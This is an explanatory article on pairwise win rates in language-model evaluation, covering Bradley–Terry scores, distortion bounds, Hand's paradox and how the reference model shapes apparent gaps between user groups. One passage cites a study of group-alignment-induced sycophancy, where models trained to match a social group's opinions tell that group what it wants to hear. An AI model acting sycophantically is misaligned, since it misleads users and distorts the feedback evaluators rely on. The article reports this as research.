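# What pairwise win rates can and cannot show about fairness across user groups

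## What a win rate is and how it becomes a fairness measure

A win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge prefers one AI model's answer to another's. Developers and researchers use win rates to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks that have no single right answer, such as drafting a letter of complaint or planning a holiday. Some also compute win rates separately for groups of users who differ in age, language, politics or taste. A gap between groups can look like evidence that the model treats them unequally, but whether it is depends on exactly what the win rate counts.

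### From a prompt to a percentage

A typical evaluation compares a *candidate model*, m, which is being tested, with a *reference model*, r, which stays the same for every candidate. (Researchers also call r the baseline or the anchor.) Both models answer the same prompt, and a *judge* picks the better answer, normally without knowing which model wrote which. The judge may be the user who typed the prompt, a hired rater or another language model. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model judge a short profile of the user so that it can estimate how satisfied that user would be. The profile includes the user's age bracket, region, level of schooling and tendency to praise or complain.

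After enough prompts, the evaluator calculates the win rate by averaging the results, counting each win as 1, each tie as one half and each loss as 0. With 130 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses in 200 comparisons, the candidate's win rate is (130 + 10) / 200, or 70%. Two equally appealing models would each score 50%.

People settled on pairwise comparison because the alternatives are awkward. A test with an answer key works for arithmetic but not for a letter of complaint, which can be good in many ways. Marks out of ten need no key, but raters have to mean the same thing by a seven. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a public voting site with too many users to set one consistent grading rubric, so they asked each user only which of two answers was better.

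Pairwise comparisons can also be cheap to run. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) says that GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, cost more than $120,000 to compile. Evaluating a model on the paper's own benchmark of pairwise comparisons cost about $20, because a language model judges the responses.

### Fixed opponents and open match-ups

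Li and colleagues built that benchmark, Arena-Hard, by filtering 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena down to 500 demanding ones. Their reference model was GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The judge compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

*AlpacaEval* is an older and simpler benchmark of the same kind, with 805 instructions. Its first reference model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which version 2.0 replaced with GPT-4 Turbo. On the original leaderboard, GPT-4 has a win rate of 95.3%, the much smaller Alpaca 7B has 26.5%, and text-davinci-003 has exactly 50.0% because it is the reference.

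Both benchmarks depart slightly from simply counting wins. The Arena-Hard judge rates its preference on a five-point scale, so a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. AlpacaEval 2.0 records how strongly the judge prefers an answer, rather than just a win or loss.

Using a single fixed opponent, called an anchor, greatly reduces the number of judgments needed. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the 750 prompts of a later version of Arena-Hard. They needed 173,250 judgments per judge to compare every pair of models, but only 16,500 to compare them all with one anchor.

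LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena by its operator, has no fixed opponent. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the models' names appear only after the vote. The interface that Chiang and colleagues described also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes.

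### From win rates to scores

On a site like LMArena some models meet strong opponents more often than others do, so their raw win rates are not comparable. The operator therefore converts the votes into one score per model. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives model m a score s_m and model r a score s_r, and makes the chance of a win a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference:

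P(m beats r) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_r − s_m))

Equal scores give a predicted win rate of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The formula can also be inverted, so that a win rate W implies a lead of ln(W / (1 − W)), which is 0.85 for 70% and 0.20 for 55%.

Leaderboards usually print these scores on the scale of the *Elo rating*, which comes from chess. A true Elo rating moves after every game, as the winner takes points from the loser. Chatbot Arena used Elo at first, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation; Elo ratings, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, depend heavily on the order in which the games happen to fall. The look of the numbers survived the switch. Arena stretches and shifts its scores into the range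 familiar from chess and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation". In the form that Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give for ratings R_m and R_r, the win chance is

P(m beats r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_r − R_m) / 400))

so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of about 91%.

On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. That seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. Even against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points, the leader's expected win rate was only 55%. An expected win rate of 70% corresponds to a lead of 147 points.

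*Utility* measures how good an answer is for a user, on a scale where differences represent sizes of benefit. A user whose utility goes from 4 to 6 gains twice as much as one whose utility goes from 4 to 5. Bradley–Terry scores are instead chosen to reproduce the win frequencies as closely as possible, and using them to measure benefit requires a further assumption about how people choose between answers.

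### Win rates for groups

To use win rates as a measure of fairness, a researcher splits the comparisons by group. The *group win rate* W_g(m,r) is the share of comparisons in group g in which the judge prefers m's answer to r's, with a tie again counting as half a win. Under *win-rate parity*, a model is fair if W_g is the same in every group. Under a second criterion, the preferred model is the one with the highest *worst-group win rate*, which is the lowest value of W_g in any group considered.

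*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) is an early case of the second kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on people's preferences, and the MaxMin variant trains for the group the model satisfies least. GPT-4 compared the trained model with Tulu2-7B, the model it started from, and the paper reported win rates of 57.78% for one user group and 55.56% for the other. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the method as the de facto framework for handling diverse preferences from a fairness viewpoint, so this kind of evidence has some standing in the field.

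Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied the worst-group idea to LMArena votes. They sorted the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt and looked for a "lottery", a rule that picks among several models with fixed probabilities. A lottery fitted to the pooled votes always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, and left a marked gap for some languages. A lottery fitted to the worst-off group spread its probability over four models and had a higher worst-group win rate. However, these groups are sets of prompts rather than people, so a bilingual engineer who writes in English counts as English. Nobody could group the Arena votes used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) much more closely by user, because those data do not identify the voters.

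For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain, so they knew who was voting. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and then chose between them. Age divided the participants most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

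Their data also show how much counting a tie as half a win can affect the win rate. Participants declared a tie in about 10% of votes on the overall winner but in 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety. If the remaining votes split 70 to 30 in both cases, the win rate would be 68% on the overall question and 57% on trust, ethics and safety. The same kind of gap will appear between two groups that differ only in how often they declare a tie.

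### Preference, gain and level

Take a candidate with a win rate of 70% in group g and 55% in group h, both against the same reference model. People use a pair of figures like this to settle at least three different questions:

- Preference: does group g prefer m to r?
- Gain: does g gain as much as h when m replaces r?
- Level: does m serve g as well as it serves h?

In both groups the judges chose m more often than r, and they did so more often in g. This is direct evidence about preference, but it doesn't show how preferences are distributed within a group, because a win rate counts comparisons rather than people. A win rate of 70% could mean that everyone in the group prefers m on seven prompts out of ten, or that seven people out of ten always prefer m and the other three never do. If the judge is a language model whose errors differ between groups, the figures may not describe the users'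 preferences at all.

The two percentages don't measure gain or level, as the invented numbers below show. Ignoring ties, suppose we could measure the quality of every answer in points that mean the same thing in both groups. All three rows have win rates of 70% in group g and 55% in group h.

| What a win or a loss is worth | Average quality with r | Average gain from m | Average quality with m |
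|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point in both groups | g 5.0, h 5.0 | g 0.40, h 0.10 | g 5.40, h 5.10 |
| 4 points for a win in h, otherwise 1 point | g 5.0, h 5.0 | g 0.40, h 1.75 | g 5.40, h 6.75 |
| 1 point in both groups | g 3.0, h 8.0 | g 0.40, h 0.10 | g 3.40, h 8.10 |

The natural reading is correct in the top row, where g gains more and ends up better off. In the middle row, h gains over four times as much as g, because m wins only slightly more often than it loses for h but wins by a wide margin. In the bottom row, g gains more but still gets far worse answers than h, as it did before. Someone who saw only the 70% and the 55% could not tell which row is true. If it were the bottom row, shifting effort from g to h to close the gap in win rates would be a mistake.

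*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) shows that gain and level also differ in practice, using models trained to match the opinions of particular social groups. The same amount of data and training produced different gains for different groups, and how well a finished model fitted a group was separate from how much training had improved the fit. The paper recommends reporting gains per group as a diagnostic but says they are "not a fairness verdict". The researchers measured those gains directly. A win rate is even further from a fairness verdict because it is only a proxy for the gain.

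LMArena users became harder to satisfy between 2023 and 2024, but the win rate did not reflect this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet across all the pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

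Chen and colleagues compared periods, but the same reasoning applies to groups. One group may find both answers acceptable and another may find both useless, yet each may still pick m 70% of the time. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) instead has evaluators rate each answer on an absolute scale, which brings back the problem of raters using the scale differently. On LMArena, voters can indicate absolute quality only through the "both are bad" button, and analysts do not always keep those votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, for example, drops them before fitting its rankings.

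## How a share of wins relates to the size of a benefit

Suppose 100 people compare an answer from the candidate model m with one from the reference model r. m's answer is 1 point better for 60 of them and 5 points worse for the other 40. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, m has a win rate of 60%. Yet replacing r with m lowers the average by 1.4 points, since (60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4.

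A vote records the direction of a preference but not its size, so a win rate can be above 50% even when the average change is negative. Suppose that with m, 60 people in group g gain 1 point each and 40 lose 5. The win rate is 60%, but the average change is −1.4 points. In group h, 60 people lose 1 point each and 40 gain 5, so the win rate is 40% and the average change is +1.4 points. Judged by win rates alone, m appears to favour g, but on average it leaves g worse off and h better off.

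Collecting more votes does not solve this. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst who knows the exact win rate between two answers. Two populations can have the same win rate but different average utilities, unless the chance of picking an answer rises linearly with its advantage in utility. With only one comparison per person, the analyst also cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposite preferences. Both have a win rate of 50% and may have an average change in utility of zero, but half the people in the split population lose a great deal when m replaces r.

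### The case for win rates

There is nevertheless a good argument for using win rates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, asked how one could score a model using only preference data, meaning prompts, pairs of answers and a label for the preferred answer in each pair. They set two conditions:

- Preference-consistency: with one prompt, one fixed answer from the candidate and one from the reference, the score must rise whenever the probability that people prefer the candidate's answer rises. Otherwise a model could score well by giving answers that people like less.
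- Prevalence-consistency: the score must weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, its score must be 0.8 times the score of the first plus 0.2 times the score of the second. The same goes for mixtures of prompts and of reference answers.

A proof shows that only one family of scores meets both prevalence-consistency and preference-consistency: the ordinary win rate and variants that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. Under prevalence-consistency, any evaluation can be broken down into single prompts with single pairs of answers, and preference-consistency determines what can count in each. Some common alternatives fail to meet both conditions. Ranking accuracy, for example, tests whether a model correctly ranks the answer pairs in a fixed dataset, even though the model might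 hardly ever produce those answers.

The proof covers evaluations that use only preference data, with no ratings, measured outcomes or assumptions about how choices relate to utility. The 40 users' 5-point losses are not in the preference data, so no score computed only from those data can reflect them. Zhang and Ranganath have shown that the alternatives to win rates make worse use of the votes. That is a strong reason to prefer win rates, but it doesn't show that votes are enough to measure benefit.

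Their result also does not determine which member of the family to use, and the choice can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose group g prefers m with probability 70% on every prompt, while group h prefers m with probability 95% on half of the prompts and 40% on the rest. The ordinary win rate is higher for g (70% versus 67.5%), but the average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is higher for h (1.27 versus 0.85). Both measures satisfy the two conditions.

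Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds version equals the average difference in score between the two models' answers. It measures the average gain only if those scores are also utilities.

### How noisy choices carry information about size

Assume that each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule based on their own utilities. A user who gets utility u(m) from one answer and u(r) from the other picks m with probability

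P(user picks m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(m) − u(r))))

Here β (beta) is the *consistency parameter*. When it is low, users choose almost at random, and when it is high, they nearly always pick the answer with the higher utility. Users' mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are, because a user who slightly prefers m will often pick r by accident, while a user who strongly prefers r will rarely pick m.

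The table applies this rule to the 60 users who gain 1 point and the 40 who lose 5. The average change is −1.4 points in every row.

| β, per point of utility | Chance that a user who gains 1 picks m | Chance that a user who loses 5 picks m | Win rate of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 27% | 43.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 88% | almost 0% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 99% | almost 0% | 59.6% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

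When β is 1, m loses more than a quarter of the votes of people who mildly prefer it, while r keeps nearly all the votes of people who strongly prefer r. The win rate of m is therefore below 50%, as it should be. Once β exceeds about 1.6, the people who mildly prefer m vote for it consistently enough to outvote those who strongly prefer r, and its win rate wrongly rises above 50%.

For very low values of β, the win rate is close to 1/2 + (β/4) × (average change). With β = 0.1, this formula gives 46.5% and the exact figure is 46.6%. In that range the win rate measures average benefit, apart from a scale factor, but all win rates are close to 50%, so an evaluator needs many comparisons to tell them apart.

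If a user voted many times on the same pair of answers, an evaluator could estimate that user's utility difference between them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the harder and more realistic case in which each user may supply only one comparison. The evaluator then sees an average over people with different utilities and cannot tell which users have which utilities.

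### From a win rate to a bound on utility

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with *distortion*, which they adapted from voting theory. It is based on the ratio of the average utility of the best available option to the average utility of the option that a rule selects from the votes. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach in any population. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best possible average utility using only votes, and a distortion of 2 means that its choice may deliver only half of the best possible average utility.

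If users never make mistakes, distortion gets worse as the number of options grows, even under the best rules. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, distortion has an upper limit that depends only on β. The argument for this limit requires all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so β here describes how reliably a user picks an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0.

Let d = u(m) − u(r) be one user's gain from m. The user's *margin* is the chance that they pick m minus the chance that they pick r:

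f(d) = 2 / (1 + e^(−βd)) − 1

As d goes from 0 to 1, the margin rises from 0 to c = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1). The curve is steepest at the start, where its slope is β/2, and then flattens. It therefore lies below the straight line with slope β/2 and above the straight line that joins its two ends, which has slope c:

c × d ≤ f(d) ≤ (β/2) × d, for d between 0 and 1

These two lines give an upper bound on the margin for any pair of utilities:

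f(u(m) − u(r)) ≤ (β/2) × u(m) − c × u(r)

If the user prefers m, the steeper line gives f(d) ≤ (β/2) × u(m) − (β/2) × u(r). Since c is at most β/2, replacing the second β/2 with c cannot lower the right-hand side. If the user prefers r, the margin is negative. The curve's negative half mirrors its positive half, so the flatter line gives f(d) ≤ c × u(m) − c × u(r). Replacing the first c with β/2 cannot lower the right-hand side either.

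The bound is linear in the two utilities, so it survives averaging over a group of people who differ. Write u_g(m) for the average utility of group g with model m. The average margin is the share of wins minus the share of losses, or 2W_g(m,r) − 1, and so

2W_g(m,r) − 1 ≤ (β/2) × u_g(m) − c × u_g(r)

If m wins at least half of its comparisons, the left-hand side is zero or more. Rearranging then gives

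u_g(r) / u_g(m) ≤ (β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

For β = 1, the factor on the right is 0.5 × 3.718 / 1.718, or 1.08, so a model that at least draws with r gives the group at least 92% of the average utility that r gives. For β = 5, the factor is 2.5 × 149.4 / 147.4, or 2.53, and the guarantee falls to 39%. The factor approaches 1 as β approaches 0 and is close to β/2 for large β.

Extending this result to distortion requires a rule whose choice no alternative beats, since that choice then at least draws with the best option. There may be no such single model, but there is always a lottery over models that does at least as well as any alternative on average. This *maximal lottery*, the kind Khalaf and colleagues fitted to LMArena votes, achieves exactly the factor above. Arena's own method, which fits one Bradley–Terry score per model, can do worse. Gölz and colleagues show that when β is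 large, its top model may give only about 1/β of the average utility of another model on the list.

The inequality also shows how much we can infer about a group's average utility from a single win rate. Suppose that group g has an average utility of 0.5 with r and that m has a win rate of 60%. For β = 1, the inequality and the version with m and r swapped put the group's average utility with m between 0.86 and 0.97, so the group has gained. For β = 5, they guarantee only that it is at least 0.28, so the group could be worse off. For example, if 73% of its members gain 0.3 and 27% lose 1, the win rate is still 60% but average utility falls by 0.05.

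### Why a better formula cannot remove the loss

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user when there are many options. Their proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. In a version with β = 5, about 20% of users get utility 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer. The other 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others.

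The minority picks answer a in 99% of its comparisons and the majority picks it in 38%, for an average of 50%. The other answers also win 50% of their comparisons with each other, so an evaluator with millions of votes would see only 50% win rates and have no reason to choose answer a. But its average utility is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 of any other answer. A pooled win rate can likewise fail to show that one model is indispensable to a small group of users.

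A second comparison from each user can help. In the example, if users' choices are independent, a user who sees a twice, against two different answers, picks it both times with probability 31%. If everyone were indifferent, the probability would be 25%. The excess shows that some users care about a more than others do. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of user types, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. They also mention asking for the best of three answers and recording how long people take to decide.

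### Distortion group by group

A lottery that is good for the whole population may be poor for some groups in it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Its algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns from one comparison per user and can give different answers to users with different group memberships. As comparisons accumulate, the bound on distortion in every group approaches the factor derived above.

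The guarantee holds only if every user chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule with the same β, an assumption that fails if groups differ in how consistently they choose. Utilities must also lie between 0 and 1, the groups must be fixed in advance, and the system must have data on which groups each user belongs to. For the same total number of comparisons, the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. To leading order, a group a quarter of the size has twice the error.

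If the members of a group largely agree, the group's distortion is lower than the general factor. It approaches 1 when nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the system is free to serve it. It is therefore better to define groups by what their members want, since people who share a demographic label may still want different answers.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They used 3,369 respondents and six groups: everyone, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm was trained on one comparison per respondent in the training data, simulated from that person's ratings. They then used other respondents' ratings to measure how well the learned policy served each group.

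The worst-group distortion, averaged over many runs, was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which finds a single maximal lottery for the whole population. The group that did worst under NLHF could therefore have had 28% more utility from its own best lottery. Serving the four coffees at random, with equal probability, scored 1.12. NLHF thus worked less well for its worst-served group than random serving did, even though it raised average utility across the population.

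The experiment supports the method more than the theory. In the main test, on coffee, the simulated respondents always followed their ratings, which corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee. In a variant with β = 4, which the theory does cover, worst-group distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF, both far below the theoretical limit of 2.07 for that β. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment, after looking at a reserved part of the data, and assumed that a rating point meant the same for everybody. Their other experiment, on answers to why the sky is blue, used ratings that a language model had made up for sixteen personas.

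Even a perfect distortion of 1 in every group would not show that the groups are equally well served, because distortion compares each group with its own best option. A group that dislikes all four coffees has a distortion of 1 if it gets the one it dislikes least, and so does a group that gets a coffee it loves. If the best available model gives group g a utility of 0.9 and group h a utility of 0.3, both can have a distortion of 1 even though g's utility is three times as high. Low distortion in every group means only that each group gets close to the best that the available answers can give it.

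### Hand's paradox and comparisons between different people

Medical researchers also count wins, usually by pairing every treated patient in a trial with every untreated one and giving the win to whichever patient has the better outcome (Lee, Fang and colleagues, *Who's Winning?*, 2026). The treated group's share of wins estimates the chance that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated patient. A doctor would rather know what share of patients do better with the treatment than they would have done without it. The statistician David Hand pointed out in 1992 that these two figures can fall on opposite sides of 50%, a result now known as *Hand's paradox*.

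Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, give an example in which two thirds of the patients are men, and the treatment helps all of them a little. It harms the women, who do better than anyone else without it and worse than anyone else with it. The treatment therefore helps 67% of patients. But when a treated patient is paired with an untreated one, the treated patient wins only if both are men, which happens in 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of pairs.

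A win rate can also be higher than the share of people who benefit. In a constructed example from *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), a random treated patient has a 65% chance of doing better than a random untreated one, although the treatment helps only 31% of patients.

Trials are vulnerable to this because no patient can be both treated and untreated, whereas a chatbot user can see both answers. When the same user compares m with r on the same prompt, the vote reflects that user's own preference, and differences between people cannot affect it. The group win rate is then the kind of figure the doctor wanted but could not get. It still does not measure the size of the preference, and a user may prefer an answer that does them no good.

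A win rate also depends on how much each user contributes. Lee and colleagues studied trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In one invented example, large sites benefit and small ones suffer. The treatment wins 2.2 times as often as it loses when every patient counts equally, but only 0.88 times as often when every site counts equally. A group's win rate has the same weakness if a few users cast most of the votes.

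Hand's paradox arises again when researchers collect scores for the two models separately and convert them into wins afterwards. Suppose two thirds of a group would give r a 3 and m an 8 out of ten, while the other third would give r a 9 and m a 2. If everyone sees both answers, 67% prefer m, and the average gain is 1 point. But if a random half of the group rates only m, the other half rates only r, and the researchers compare random ratings from the two halves, m wins only when an 8 is compared with a 3, which happens 44% of the time. The same thing can happen if m and r answer different prompts, because one model's answer to an easy prompt may be compared with the other's answer to a hard one.

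Separate scores can also create a gap in win rates between groups that have gained equally. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that the two kinds of comparison are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as a treatment that adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. Even then, they agree on which model is better but can differ on how often it wins. Suppose every user in two groups rates m half a point above r, and ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in group g and 2 points in group h. If each user sees both answers, m wins every time in both groups. If different users rate the two models, m wins 76% of the time in g and 57% in h, only because ratings vary more between users in h.

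Researchers who have only separate scores can reduce the problem by comparing scores from similar cases. Even and Josse pair each treated patient with the most similar untreated one, which in their example brings the share of wins back to 67%. For chatbots, researchers would match on the prompt and on whatever user characteristics affect which model suits them. This works only to the extent that those characteristics have been recorded.

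Researchers can also compare average scores instead of counting wins. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) points out that a difference in means is the same whether one compares people with themselves or with others. In the example with scores out of ten, m averages 6 and r averages 5, so the average gain is 1 point however the researchers pair the users.

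## How the reference model shapes the gap between groups

When each user sees both answers, differences between users no longer distort the count of wins, but the result still depends on the reference model, r. A group's win rate can be high because m serves that group well or because r serves it badly.

### The gap identity

Suppose that everyone in group g gets utility u_g(m) from the candidate and u_g(r) from the reference, that users choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, and that both groups have the same consistency parameter β. We can then measure utility in *logits*, the units in which β equals 1. Write L_g for the log-odds of a win in group g, ln(W_g / (1 − W_g)). Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives

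L_g = u_g(m) − u_g(r)

The same holds for group h. Subtracting one equation from the other and regrouping the terms gives

L_g − L_h = [u_g(m) − u_h(m)] − [u_g(r) − u_h(r)]

The difference between the groups' log-odds of winning therefore equals the gap in how well m serves them minus the gap in how well r serves them. It equals m's gap only if r serves both groups equally well. Two invented cases show what happens when r does not.

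| | Utility with m | Utility with r | Log-odds of a win | Win rate of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m serves both groups equally | g 8, h 8 | g 7, h 5 | g 1, h 3 | g 73%, h 95% |
| m serves h worse | g 8, h 6 | g 7, h 5 | g 1, h 1 | g 73%, h 73% |

In the top row, the 22-point gap comes entirely from r, whose answers are 2 logits worse for h. In the bottom row, m is as unequal as r, and win-rate parity holds exactly. Parity only requires m to be as unequal as r, so if r is unfair, a developer who removes that unfairness from m fails the test.

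The worst-group win rate has the same weakness. Suppose a developer is choosing between a model that gives g 8 and h 6 and a model that gives both groups 7. Against the reference in the table, the unequal model has a worst-group win rate of 73% and the equal one has 50%, so the developer picks the unequal model and leaves h with 6 when it could have had 7. Against a reference that gives both groups 5, the unequal model still has 73% but the equal one has 88%, so the developer picks the equal model.

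If two candidates are compared with the same reference, the difference between their gaps doesn't depend on r, because r's term cancels. Switching from the unequal model to the equal one moves the gap by 2 logits in favour of h, whichever reference the developer uses. The developer can therefore tell which candidate is relatively better for h, but not which one comes closer to treating the groups equally.

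Because people in a real group have different utilities, the identity holds exactly for the average of their individual log-odds, but only roughly for the log-odds of the group's overall win rate.

### One model against four references

Older results from *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) show how much the reference model can matter. The paper tested a version of Aya 23 8B, an open multilingual model, after further training on preference data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of four reference models in 23 languages. The table gives the win rates for English and Chinese.

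| Reference model | English | Chinese | Chinese minus English, in points | Chinese minus English, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B before the further training | 59.0% | 55.5% | −3.5 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 56.8% | 61.5% | +4.8 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39.5% | 73.5% | +34.0 | +1.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.3% | 86.5% | +47.3 | +2.29 |

The candidate is the same in every row, so according to the identity the differences between rows come from the references. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts per language. With that sample size, the gaps in the top two rows could be chance, but the gaps against Mistral and Llama 3 are far too large for that.

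The candidate's win rate against Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3 was lower in English than in any of the other 22 languages, but English was its best language of the 15 tested on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It scored 54.0% in English, 47.1% in Chinese and 39.8% in Hindi, its worst language on the test. Yet Hindi had the highest win rate of all 23 languages against the original Aya model. Someone using the win rates against Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3 to find the worst-served group would have picked English speakers. The MMLU scores make that conclusion hard to believe, though they don't prove that English speakers got the best answers, because a knowledge test does not measure how good a letter or a summary is.

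The more recent *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small open models with Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts in Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese. All eight had their highest win rate in Chinese, a pattern that may also come from the reference model. This result is unsurprising for Qwen3.5-9B, which comes from a Chinese company, but the Swiss model Apertus-8B also did better in Chinese, winning 13% of its comparisons there and only 2% to 4% in the other languages.

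If Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker in Chinese than in the other three languages, that would raise every candidate's Chinese win rate. Those rates could also be higher because all eight models learned from more Chinese text than Polish, or because the judge, Gemma 4 31B, treats Chinese answers differently. Translating the judge's instructions into each language barely changed the results, so the language of the instructions is probably not the cause. The win rates alone are not enough to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

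A reference model that works equally well in every language would be hard to find. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes models as systematically more proficient in some languages than in others, because English and a few other languages dominate the training text. For languages with little text, some developers leave the data out, while others deliberately invest in it. The benchmark's grammar scores would not help an evaluator find a model that is equally good in every language, because the test items differ between languages, so scores can be compared only within one language.

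### Why comparisons cannot reveal how well a group is served

Comparing r with other models can't measure r's own gap, because users respond only to differences in utility. Adding the same number to all of a group's utilities changes none of its choices.

Suppose m gives both groups a utility of 8, while r gives g 7 and h 5. If both of h's utilities were 2 higher, h would get 10 from m and 7 from r. The win rate in h would still be 95%, but m would serve h better than g. If they were 2 lower instead, h would get 6 from m and 3 from r. The win rate would again be 95%, but m would serve h worse than g. We can't distinguish these cases with any number of votes. Adding more models doesn't help, because their utilities for h would shift by the same amount.

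Psychologists call this the problem of the *scale origin*. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, points out that someone may prefer one item to another without finding either attractive. Purely relative, or *ipsative*, scores therefore limit what researchers can conclude about differences between people. If a personality questionnaire makes people choose between "I am organised" and "I am sociable", two people may both choose "organised" although one is far more organised than the other. Their scores rank each person's traits but do not show who has more of a trait.

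Rating systems for language models have the same problem. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) considers ratings fitted separately to votes on different tasks, such as coding or questions in Chinese. Each set of ratings has its own arbitrary zero, so comparing a model's coding rating with its rating in Chinese is meaningless. Ratings fitted separately for different user groups can't be compared for the same reason.

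Their system does allow such comparisons. It gives each model a base rating plus an adjustment for each task, and fits them under a prior assumption that adjustments are probably close to zero. Votes only compare models with each other, so they can't show whether all the models' ratings should shift by the same amount on a task. The prior determines that shift instead. If the prior is equally strong for every model, the adjustments for a task average exactly zero across models in the best fit. This amounts to assuming that the average model is as good in Chinese as it is overall, so the ratings would not show it if every model were worse in Chinese.

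Fixing one model's score has a similar effect. Lushtaku and colleagues put ratings from several voting sites on one scale by anchoring them to a model that appears on every site. If researchers did this with groups of users, they would be assuming that the anchor model serves every group equally well, which is what they need to find out.

Information about levels has to come from outside the comparisons. Market researchers face this problem with MaxDiff, a survey method in which people pick the best and worst items from a list. In *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, Orme (2009) writes that the method avoids bias from differences in how people use rating scales, which makes it particularly useful across cultures. But the scores are relative, so Orme adds calibration questions to put them on an absolute scale.

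### References that are too strong or too weak

Even a reference that serves everyone equally can be a bad choice if it is much stronger or weaker than the candidates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect by using each of their 22 models in turn as the reference, with five language models as judges. For comparison, each judge also evaluated every pair of models in a *round robin*, which took 866,250 judgments in total.

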